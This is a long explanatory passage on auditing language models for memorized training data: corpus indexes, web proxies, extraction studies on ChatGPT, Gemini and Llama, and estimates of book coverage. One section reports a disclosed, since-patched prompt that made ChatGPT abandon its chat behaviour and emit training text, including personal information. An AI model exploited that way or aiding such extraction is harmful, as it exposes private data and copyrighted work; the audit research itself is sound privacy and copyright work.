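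Ignoring small differences in formatting recovers many of the matches that exact search misses. Of 400 test phrases, infini-gram found no match for 12.3%. It distinguishes capitals from small letters, and it treats a word differently depending on whether its first token starts a new word or continues one. SoftMatcha 2's exact search ignores those differences and found no match for 5.8%. Its fuzzy search, which also accepts similar words, found no match for 2.3%. Nearly two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from ignoring formatting, which an auditor can do by converting the corpus to a plain format before indexing it and converting each query the same way.

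For the fuzzy search, SoftMatcha 2 represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. If each word has ten near-synonyms, a ten-word phrase has ten billion variants, which is too many to check one by one, so the program extends the phrase one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words like "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then adds words like "gold", drops every pair that never occurs, and goes on to the next word. This eliminates most combinations early, and 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds.

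Yoneda and colleagues tested what fuzzy matching adds to exact matching by searching for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them as contaminated. Fuzzy matching flagged 36 more, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand. In 18 of the 29, the corpus had a slightly altered version of the question, for instance with an extra comma. In the other 11, it had the same problem with different numbers. For example, one benchmark asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus has the problem with 139 and 19. Both kinds can inflate a benchmark score, but only the 18 near-copies count as the same text in a memorization audit, and they add about 5% to what exact matching found.

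The program accepts queries of at most 12 words, because its index grows with the maximum query length, so an auditor has to split a longer passage into overlapping pieces. It also compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

Cutting a text into pieces helps with exact search too. Xu and colleagues took the 50-character piece starting at each word of a benchmark question, and called the question contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. If a few words have been altered, only the pieces that contain them fail to match. However, the matching pieces may come from different documents, and short texts can match by accident. The question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a list of unrelated practice sentences for English learners. An auditor should retrieve the matching documents and read them before calling the text a member.

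Finding every near-copy within a corpus takes much more computing than searching for a particular text. Vu and colleagues compared documents by the words they contain and removed the near-duplicates before building their index. They report that this step took about 1.6 million minutes of computing and the indexing took about 9,200.

A search by subject depends even less on the original wording. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) had a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", and looked these up with infini-gram. On a test collection, the added terms raised the share of relevant documents the search could find from 70% to 85%. The search took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary keyword search. This could help someone find where a model picked up an idea, but it is little use for detecting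 memorization, because two articles on the same subject need not share a sentence.

### Starting from the model's output

So far the auditor has started with a text and searched the corpus for it. An index also lets the auditor take anything the model writes and find the parts that occur in the training data.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a public tool that does this for the OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the data used to train the model as an assistant. A response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 stretches of text, and looking up each one would take too long, so the tool does only one lookup for each starting position. It takes the text from that position to the end of the response and finds where it would fall in the sorted list. That whole text almost never occurs in the corpus, but the longest match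 from that position must be at the start of one of the two neighboring entries. In the banana table, "anab" would fall between rows 3 and 4, both of which begin with "ana", so the longest match has three letters.

The search takes about 960 disk reads per token, and the disks can perform 80,000 reads a second. Searching for matches to an average response of 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on a machine without a GPU. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten training documents for each. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output. The model may have learned the phrase from another copy, or put it together from ordinary words.

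Barmina and colleagues used the same idea for a systematic test called PropMe. Their own version of the tracing program processed 64 training passages in 7 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for their reconstruction of OLMoTrace. They then measured how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), a Danish model developed from it, and OLMo 3 32B. Each model generated 10,000 continuations for every type of prompt and corpus. The table shows how many of these shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data.

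| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences close to the training data in subject and style | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of training documents | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3. Given no prompt, it often wrote programming exercises and code, which made up 72 of the 100 OLMo 3 matches that the researchers inspected. Comma mostly produced licenses, code and page templates. Repetition in the corpus does not fully explain these results. Even among passages that occur only once, Comma produced long matches slightly more often without a prompt (6.6%) than with the opening of a training document (5.1%).

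When the models in this study received the opening of a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of their outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches came from other documents in the corpus. The standard test would have missed these because it compares each output only with the expected continuation, and only a search of the whole corpus can find them.

The study also shows why a short match is weak evidence of memorization. The researchers discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences because they occurred word for word in OLMo 3's training data. In the remaining sentences, the longest match averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens but reached 49 in one case, just below the 50-token threshold. The researchers took that threshold from earlier work and did not calibrate it on their own corpora. The method misses paraphrases, and it requires the full corpus, so it cannot be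 used on most models.

### Running the model on its own training data

To learn whether the model has memorized a passage, the auditor has to run the model, and the compute this takes depends on how much text there is to test.

A model with N parameters, or weights, takes about 2N operations to score one token, because it multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total. Training starts with the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each layer's parameters. Each of these two steps takes about another 2N operations, so training on a token takes about 6N, three times as many as scoring it. These estimates leave out the work of relating tokens to one another, which matters more in long documents.

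The auditor can run the standard test by scoring text, without generating any. The auditor cuts the corpus into 100-token pieces, runs the model on each piece, and checks whether it gave the true token the highest probability at each of the last 50 positions. If it did, the model would have produced those 50 tokens when given the first 50. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million GPU-hours. Scoring its 15 trillion training tokens once would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or nearly $5 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

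Even this would test only one way of dividing the corpus. A memorized passage may span two pieces, and to avoid missing it the auditor would have to start a new piece at every token. The model would then process each token 100 times, and the test would take about 33 times as much compute as training the model did.

A developer cannot avoid this cost by recording token probabilities during training. Training computes those probabilities just before the model learns from the text, so for a passage the model sees only once, the record shows how well the model predicted it before it could have memorized it.

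### What a sample can replace

An auditor who wants only the overall memorization rate can test a random sample of passages. If 1% of passages are memorized and the auditor tests 10,000, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points. This margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the corpus size. At 100 tokens each, the 10,000 passages total a million tokens, which Llama 3.1 70B could score in about nine GPU-minutes for around 30 cents.

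A random sample identifies very few of the passages a model memorized. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, and at a rate of 1%, the model has memorized 1.5 billion of them. A sample of 10,000 passages would identify about a hundred. Sampling is even worse at finding rare and harmful cases. If an auditor finds no memorized phone numbers in the 10,000 passages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, or 45 million passages.

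An index can make the sample more useful. Models memorize repeated text more often, so an auditor can count the copies of each candidate passage and test more of the frequent ones, as long as they correct the final estimate for the uneven selection. An auditor who cares about phone numbers can search for documents that contain them and test only those. Someone asking about a particular book can test all of it instead of sampling. A novel of 100,000 words has around 135,000 tokens, and scoring a passage that starts at each token costs a few dollars at most.

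Some definitions of memorization take far more compute to test because they require a second model. Counterfactual memorization is the difference between how well models predict a text when it was in their training data and how well they predict it when it was not. This separates memorization from predictability more directly than any test on a single model, since a proverb that the model could have learned from other documents scores close to zero. But it requires training the model again without the text, and more than once, because training involves chance. Researchers can reduce the compute needed per text by training many models on random halves of the corpus, so that each text is missing from about half of them. This is practical for small models, but each additional run of Llama 3.1 70B on the full corpus would take another 7 million GPU-hours.

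### Is the index expensive for the developer?

Searching the training data would cost the developer little compared with training the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $14 million. Building an index of its training data would cost between $6,300 and $25,000, less than 0.2% of that. Storing the infini-gram version for a year would add $126,000, which is under 1% of the training cost, and infini-gram mini would cut the storage cost to about $38,000. The developer may already have done part of the work, because suffix arrays are also a standard tool for removing repeated passages from a corpus before training.

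These figures exclude salaries, the machine that answers queries, and the work of establishing which files the model was trained on. That work can be difficult if the developer has mixed, filtered and revised its data many times. The developer also has to rebuild the index for each new corpus. Yet a university group in Denmark indexed the OLMo 3 data, so a company that can train such a model can hardly claim that it can't afford a search.

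Cost is a much stronger objection to running the model on the whole corpus, which costs a large fraction of the training budget. But few audits need to do this, because authors and publishers ask about particular texts, and regulators can estimate the overall rate of memorization from a sample.

Outside auditors can rent the same machines as the developer at the same prices, but they can't access its secret corpus. They can index only public text, such as the 9 TB collection that researchers assembled to check ChatGPT for memorized text.

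## Checking model outputs against public web text

An auditor who cannot see the training corpus can search for the model's outputs in public web text instead. Developers take much of their training data from the public web, so a large enough public collection probably contains many of the same documents and can serve as a proxy corpus. The auditor has the model generate a lot of text, looks up each stretch of it in the proxy, and counts the long exact matches. This requires only the model's text output, so it works on a commercial chatbot.

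### Searching the web by hand

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used Google as a proxy for GPT-2's training data. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2 and ranked them with six scores. Most of the scores favored text to which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability than a cruder measure would suggest, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. The researchers chose 1,800 samples from the top of these rankings, and one of four people searched the web for each. They counted a sample as memorized if a non-trivial part of it matched a web page exactly.

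The researchers found that 604 of the 1,800 GPT-2 samples they checked were memorized. Because they had picked the samples that looked most likely to be memorized, this is not the rate at which GPT-2 normally reproduces training text. The memorized samples included 109 of news, 79 of log files or error reports, and 32 that contained contact details. OpenAI then compared all 1,800 samples with GPT-2's training data. Outside auditors of a closed model can rarely arrange such a comparison.

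Checking by hand was slow, and the confirmed text amounted to only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, as Nasr and colleagues later calculated.

### A nine-terabyte proxy

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues replaced the search engine with their own index. They merged four public training sets, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, and removed duplicate documents. This left 9 TB, more than half of it from Dolma. The suffix array, the sorted index described in the previous section, was 45 TB. That was too large for one machine's memory, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores. Disk access accounted for over half of that time.

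They first tried the method on the nine open models, whose training data they could search directly, without a proxy. Each model generated a billion tokens, and between 0.16% and 1.44% of those tokens were part of a 50-token match with the training data. For GPT-Neo 6B, they also had a list of 5,010 passages that the model could complete when given the true openings. Several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts contained 1,799 of these passages, or 36%. The output also contained 618 memorized passages that the standard test of prompting with true openings had missed. Checking a model's free output for matches therefore finds much of what it has memorized, but far from all.

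Nasr and colleagues then used the proxy for models whose developers had not released the training data.

| Model | Tokens in 50-token matches | Distinct 50-token sequences found |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.094% | 108,787 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.852% | Not reported |

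A low rate can mean that the model memorized little, or that the proxy resembles its training data less. For Falcon the second explanation is unlikely, because RefinedWeb is part of Falcon's training data. OPT's developer trained it on relatively little text for its size, which probably explains much of its low rate. For most closed models an auditor cannot separate the two explanations, so a small difference in rate between developers' models is weak evidence that one memorized more than the other.

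### Why 50 tokens

The count also depends on the minimum match length. If the minimum were five tokens, nearly everything anyone writes would count as copied. One ChatGPT output in the study contained the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which also occurs in the proxy, but the researchers considered the match a coincidence.

They required matches of at least 50 tokens, double the longest overlap they found between the training sets and later news articles, excluding quotations. They also discarded matches with too little variety, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers, which can be long without being distinctive.

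The rule is deliberately strict, so it misses a memorized sentence of 30 tokens or a long passage with a changed word every few lines. Nasr and colleagues call the minimum length "somewhat arbitrary" but report that their comparisons between models changed little with other minimums. But they calibrated it on news. Legal notices and code are more formulaic, so an auditor checking them should repeat the calibration on recent documents of the same kind.

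### More than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT

ChatGPT, then a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first looked safer than any of these models. The researchers prompted it with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, as they had the open models, and only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a match. The rate was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, the smallest model in the comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, had a rate about 40 times ChatGPT's.

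The rate rose once the researchers found the prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that this flaw has since been patched.

The 2025 version reports that $200 worth of queries yielded 27,171 distinct training passages. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. The matches also included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a *Nature* paper and a bitcoin address. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the researchers could find in the proxy.

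These matches gave the researchers a list of texts that were almost certainly in ChatGPT's training data, which outsiders seldom have. They took the 1,000 longest and asked ChatGPT to complete each one from its true opening. ChatGPT produced the exact next 50 tokens in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the Instruct model. Both models had evidently memorized the same passages in early training, and ChatGPT's later training mostly stopped it from continuing them on request.

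### How much a larger proxy would find

A larger proxy contains more of the secret corpus, so auditors can use it to confirm more of the memorized output. Nasr and colleagues measured this by repeating their count with random subsets of their 9 TB collection. With a 200 GB subset, they found slightly under 20% of the memorized text that they found with the full collection. A 45-fold increase in size thus yielded about five times as much text, an average gain of about a third per doubling. The gain shrinks as the proxy grows, and they estimated that doubling the full collection would add about 20%.

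The 45.6 TB that Xu and colleagues indexed in 2025 is five times the size of the 2023 proxy, but by this estimate, searching it would find at most about 50% more.

That projection assumes that the added text resembles the text already in the proxy, but sources differ greatly in how many passages they confirm. RefinedWeb (about 1 TB) confirmed fewer ChatGPT passages than the Pile (400 GB). RedPajama confirmed many, but almost all of them were already in the other collections. An auditor with limited disk space should therefore add a different kind of text, such as code, books or research papers, before adding another general web crawl.

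A manual check also suggests that the 20% figure is too low for a proxy with more varied sources. The researchers searched Google for 494 ChatGPT outputs in 50-token pieces and found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70 in the proxy. Some of the difference arose because only the manual search counted nearly exact matches, but Google also covers many pages that are in none of the four datasets. For a small audit, it is worth searching the web by hand for a random sample of the unmatched outputs to estimate roughly how much the proxy misses.

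### Estimating the total from repeated finds

The number of passages found also rises with the number of queries, so an auditor who stops after spending $200 doesn't learn how many more passages further queries would find. Nasr and colleagues drew on a problem from ecology to estimate that number.

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, someone can catch N of them, mark them and put them back. Later they catch K fish and count the L that have marks. If marked fish make up the same share of the second catch as of the lake, the lake holds about N × K / L fish. For instance, if 100 fish are marked and 20 of the next 100 caught have marks, the estimate is 500.

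The formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the lake holds 100 bold fish, each with a 90% chance of being caught on any day, and 900 shy fish, each with a 10% chance. The first catch is 90 bold fish and 90 shy ones, so 180 fish get marks. The second catch is again 180, including about 81 marked bold fish and 9 marked shy ones. The formula gives 180 × 180 / 90 = 360, although the lake holds 1,000 fish. The estimate is too low because most of the bold fish are caught both times, which makes it seem that few fish are left to catch.

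Mark-and-recapture badly undercounts memorized passages because a model produces some of them far more often than others. It produces a common software license again and again, but might produce a particular person's email signature only once in a billion tokens.

The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next find will be new by dividing the number of passages seen exactly once by the total number of finds, including repeats. If an auditor has made 1,000 finds and 300 passages have appeared only once, the next find has about a 30% chance of being new. The method doesn't require passages to be equally likely. To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues used the estimated probabilities to simulate the next find, updated the counts, and repeated this many times. They also smoothed the counts because the estimates for rare passages are noisy.

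The method still underestimates the total when few sequences have been found, because the rarest ones have not yet appeared in the sample. In a billion tokens generated by GPT-Neo 6B, the team found 591,475 distinct sequences, from which the estimator predicted a total of 3.6 million. Three other methods from ecology predicted between 2.3 and 2.5 million. When the team generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million, more than eight times the highest estimate.

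For ChatGPT, the estimator gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of the passages only once, so most further finds would also have been new, and the true total was probably much higher. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, the total would be hundreds of millions of heavily overlapping sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This larger estimate is much less certain than the minimum because it relies on a comparison with a single open model.

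Extrapolation cannot correct for gaps in the proxy. It estimates how many passages would match the proxy if the auditor kept querying the model, so it leaves out any text the proxy lacks.

### Text that no public index contains

Some of the text a model memorized is not in any public collection. A developer may have licensed a newspaper's archive or trained on its users' conversations. Other pages were public when the developer collected them but have since disappeared. Public crawls also cover the web unevenly. Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites that require payment or a login, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. The owners of these sources also have the most reason to want an audit. The number of matches is therefore a lower bound on what the model reproduced, and finding no match for a passage is not evidence that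 the model invented it.

Exact search misses lightly edited code as well as prose. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many files share. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a method based on overlapping fingerprints did.

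### What a match is evidence of

A match between a model's output and public web text shows that the text is public, but not that the model trained on it, because models can complete some text they have never seen. Training becomes the likely explanation when the text is long or rare. A bitcoin address is short but random, so a model has almost no chance of producing one by chance, whereas an idiom of the same length could have come from many sources.

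The number of copies in the proxy is useful only when considered with the length of the text. A short phrase may occur on thousands of pages because thousands of people thought of it independently, whereas a 300-word license occurs on that many because people copied it. A model that reproduces the license has almost certainly trained on one of those copies.

AI-written web pages have added another source of error. In a July 2026 web crawl, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. If someone posts a chatbot's answer online and a crawler collects it, the chatbot may later write the same sentences and match its own earlier output. An auditor can avoid this by using only text collected before the model's release. But if the developer collected training data after the proxy was collected, the proxy will lack any newer text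 the model was trained on.

### Rates for newer models

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed later study with a public proxy, and it examines what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, then searched for the outputs in 10 TB of web text collected up to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They subtracted any part of a match that the model could have copied from the prompt.

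Between 7% (Gemini 1.5) and 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the text belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters. These figures are not comparable with the 0.02% for ChatGPT, because 50 characters is only about a quarter to a third as long as 50 tokens. At 50 characters, many matches are stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

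Aerni and colleagues used two comparisons to estimate how much of this was coincidence. For the first, they collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The typical human text had no 50-character match. The average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

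For the second comparison, the models wrote news articles about real events from before and after their training cutoffs. Overlap with the proxy was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This difference is evidence of memorization but probably overstates it, because the proxy, like the training data, contains no reports of the later events. A model could not match such a report even by chance.

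The type of task affected the overlap rate more than the choice of model did. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%, and explanatory writing in general had three to ten times the overlap of creative writing. Instructing Llama 3.1 to avoid existing text cut its rate from about 16% to 6%, but some outputs still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters. An auditor who publishes a single percentage should therefore also publish the tasks and any standing instructions.

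The 2025 version of the ChatGPT study also tested two newer models, using the 50-token rule and the 9 TB proxy. Nasr and colleagues recovered text from 23 training documents with $113 worth of queries to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they prompted GPT-4 with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, 0.60% of its output tokens belonged to a match. After they trained it further through OpenAI's customization service, the rate was between 4.8% and 11.4%, excluding matches to the text used for that training.

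These appear to be the most recent rates for closed models measured against a public web proxy, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer research has mostly taken other approaches. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) compares outputs with particular books, so it needs no proxy because the auditor already has the text. The longest nearly exact passage each model produced from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was too long to be due to chance, at 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1.

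Other researchers use the same public indexes to measure originality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) searches about 1.4 trillion tokens for phrases from a text and computes the share of the text's words that belong to no matching phrase of a given length. A low score means that the text resembles existing writing, whether or not the model trained on it. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) also measures originality by phrase matching, but it limits its main study to models with known training data, on the grounds that originality can't be estimated accurately for other models.

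## Asking a model to continue a text

An auditor who already has the suspect text, such as a novel or a newspaper's archive, does not need a corpus. Prompting the model with the opening of each passage can reveal memorized text that it would almost never write unprompted. This method works on any model that returns text, although a chatbot may need to be told to continue the passage instead of discussing it.

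### From passages to a percentage

The standard test covers a single passage of 100 tokens, so an auditor checks a whole book by repeating the test along its length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* starts with the first 100 tokens of a book and moves forward ten characters for each new test. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages. The passages overlap this much because outsiders rarely know how a developer split up a book for training, and a model may reproduce a memorized sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

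The auditor then marks every character that lies inside at least one successful suffix:

coverage = characters inside at least one successful suffix ÷ characters in the book

Suppose a text of 1,000 characters has two successful suffixes, one from character 101 to 300 and the other from 201 to 400. Together they cover 300 characters, so coverage is 30%. In the book study, each character falls in about 20 suffixes and is covered if any of them succeeds. Coverage can therefore be much higher than the share of passages that succeed, and an auditor should report both.

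The test supplies the true opening of every passage, so the tester must already have the book. Coverage of 90% therefore does not mean that someone without a copy could get 90% of the book out of the model.

The percentage also depends on the prefix and suffix lengths the auditor chooses, so a coverage figure means little without them. A longer suffix is better evidence of memorization, but the model is less likely to produce it. If every token has a 90% probability, the chance of getting 50 in a row right is about 0.5%, and the chance for 100 is about 0.003%. A longer prefix makes the model more likely to produce the suffix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

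### One answer or many

Greedy decoding gives the auditor one output per passage and shows only whether it matched. As with the *Gatsby* passage, a likely suffix can fail this test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) describes one such failure in Pythia 12B. The model's most probable token was correct at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix. At the 37th, the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original. Sampling each token from the 40 most likely instead gave the model a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

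An auditor who samples has to decide how many times to try. As in the *Gatsby* example, the chance of at least one copy in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance on each try. To be 95% sure of a copy, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3. For small p, the bottom is close to −p, so the number of tries is about 3/p.

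| Probability of the suffix | Typical probability per token | Tries needed on average | Tries for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 87.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The second column gives the probability each of the 50 tokens would need if all were equally likely. A suffix with a probability of 0.001 rarely comes up in sampling, but the model still picks the right token about seven times out of eight at each step.

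The formula also implies that if n tries produce no copy, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred failed tries therefore rule out probabilities above about 3%, but not lower ones.

Accurately estimating p, the probability that a single try produces a copy, takes many more tries than producing one copy does. At p = 0.001, 3,000 tries yield three copies on average, too few to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002. With 100,000 tries, the auditor would expect about 100 copies and a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

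With open weights, the auditor can skip this sampling and score the true text in a single pass, a technique called teacher forcing, then multiply the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens to get p. Measuring a probability of 0.001 this way takes no more computation than measuring one of 0.5. Sampling every overlapping passage of *The Great Gatsby* 3,000 times would take 81 million continuations and cost about $40,000, assuming $10 per million output tokens. In the book study, which used the probabilities directly, an average experiment took about three GPU-hours.

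Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, whose emails are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited tries, sampling would extract 9.04%. It could never produce the rest, because it chose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step and each remaining email contains a token outside that set. For Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

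Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is for an ordinary user, because chatbots usually sample. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling would need more than 169 tries per email to match the number of emails extracted by greedy decoding, if an email counts as extracted only when those tries have at least a 99.9% chance of producing it. The choice of decoding method can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

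Given enough tries, a model can produce text it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails from a spam collection outside the Pile. Within 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. An auditor planning that many tries should run the same number on control texts.

### Two hundred books

The book study applied this method to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection described earlier. The researchers drew 100 books at random and picked the others by hand, including popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. The work took 394 GPU-days.

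The test detected almost no memorization of most books by most models. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had less than 2% coverage of most of the books, but its coverage of a few was very high, as the table shows for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffixes of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
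|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data explains very little of the difference between them. Size explains some of it, since small models generally memorized less. But Llama 1 65B memorized far less of *Harry Potter* than Llama 3.1 70B, which is only slightly larger. Later versions of Llama generally memorized more than earlier versions of similar size, though the study does not establish why.

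Coverage also varied between models from different developers. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while the similar-sized Qwen 2.5 72B had 5.8% and DeepSeek V1 67B had 3.9%. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3. However, the models often reproduced the same passages. The seven largest all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines quoted on many websites.

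A low average across books does not show how much of any particular book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers think this variation makes class actions a poor fit for copyright claims about memorization, because one author's result does not carry over to another.

Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that researchers could generate a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book from a few words. They gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. Each step used beam search, a decoding method that tracks several likely continuations instead of one. The only other help they gave was to add the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The copy had a similarity score of 0.992 out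 of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting.

The researchers ran two sets of controls to check for false positives. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations, including a Bible passage and a line from a Barack Obama speech. The other tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold, but no other suffix had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. An auditor should therefore remove copyright pages and quotations from a book before computing a percentage. The controls also suggest that the 0.1% threshold is very strict and misses much memorized text. A later section explains the alternative, which is to calibrate a threshold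 for each book.

### Counting near-copies

The auditor can allow for small differences, such as a changed comma, by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Under a typical rule, a 50-token continuation counts as a match if it is within five edits of the original.

With greedy decoding, checking for near-copies takes almost no extra computation, because the auditor has only one continuation to compare. The probability of getting any near-copy is much harder to compute, since it is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens, and teacher forcing can score only one of them at a time.

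Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, avoid scoring variants that the model would practically never write. Their version of beam search works as follows:

1. Give the model the prefix and keep the 20 most probable partial continuations.
2. Extend each one with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keep the best 20.
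3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates at the last step.
4. Discard every candidate more than five edits from the true suffix and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-copies. When a passage is memorized, the search still finds most of the probability, because a probable continuation consists mostly of the model's top choices. Any token that is not the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most (1/2)¹⁰, just under 0.001. A continuation with a probability above 0.001 must therefore take the top choice in at least 41 of the 50 positions.

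The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 continuations, while a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 continuations. For the *Gatsby* sentence about "careless people", the probability that a sampled continuation matches rose from 0.14 for exact copies to at least 0.716 when near-copies were also counted. Three samples would be enough for a 95% chance of getting a near-copy, compared with 20 for the exact text.

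Cooper and colleagues tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and counted the share that each method extracted:

| | Exact copy | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing edits raised the greedy rate more than switching to probabilities did. An auditor who cannot see probabilities can therefore detect much of what the exact test misses by comparing the outputs less strictly. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, all four rates stayed near zero, so allowing five edits produced few chance matches.

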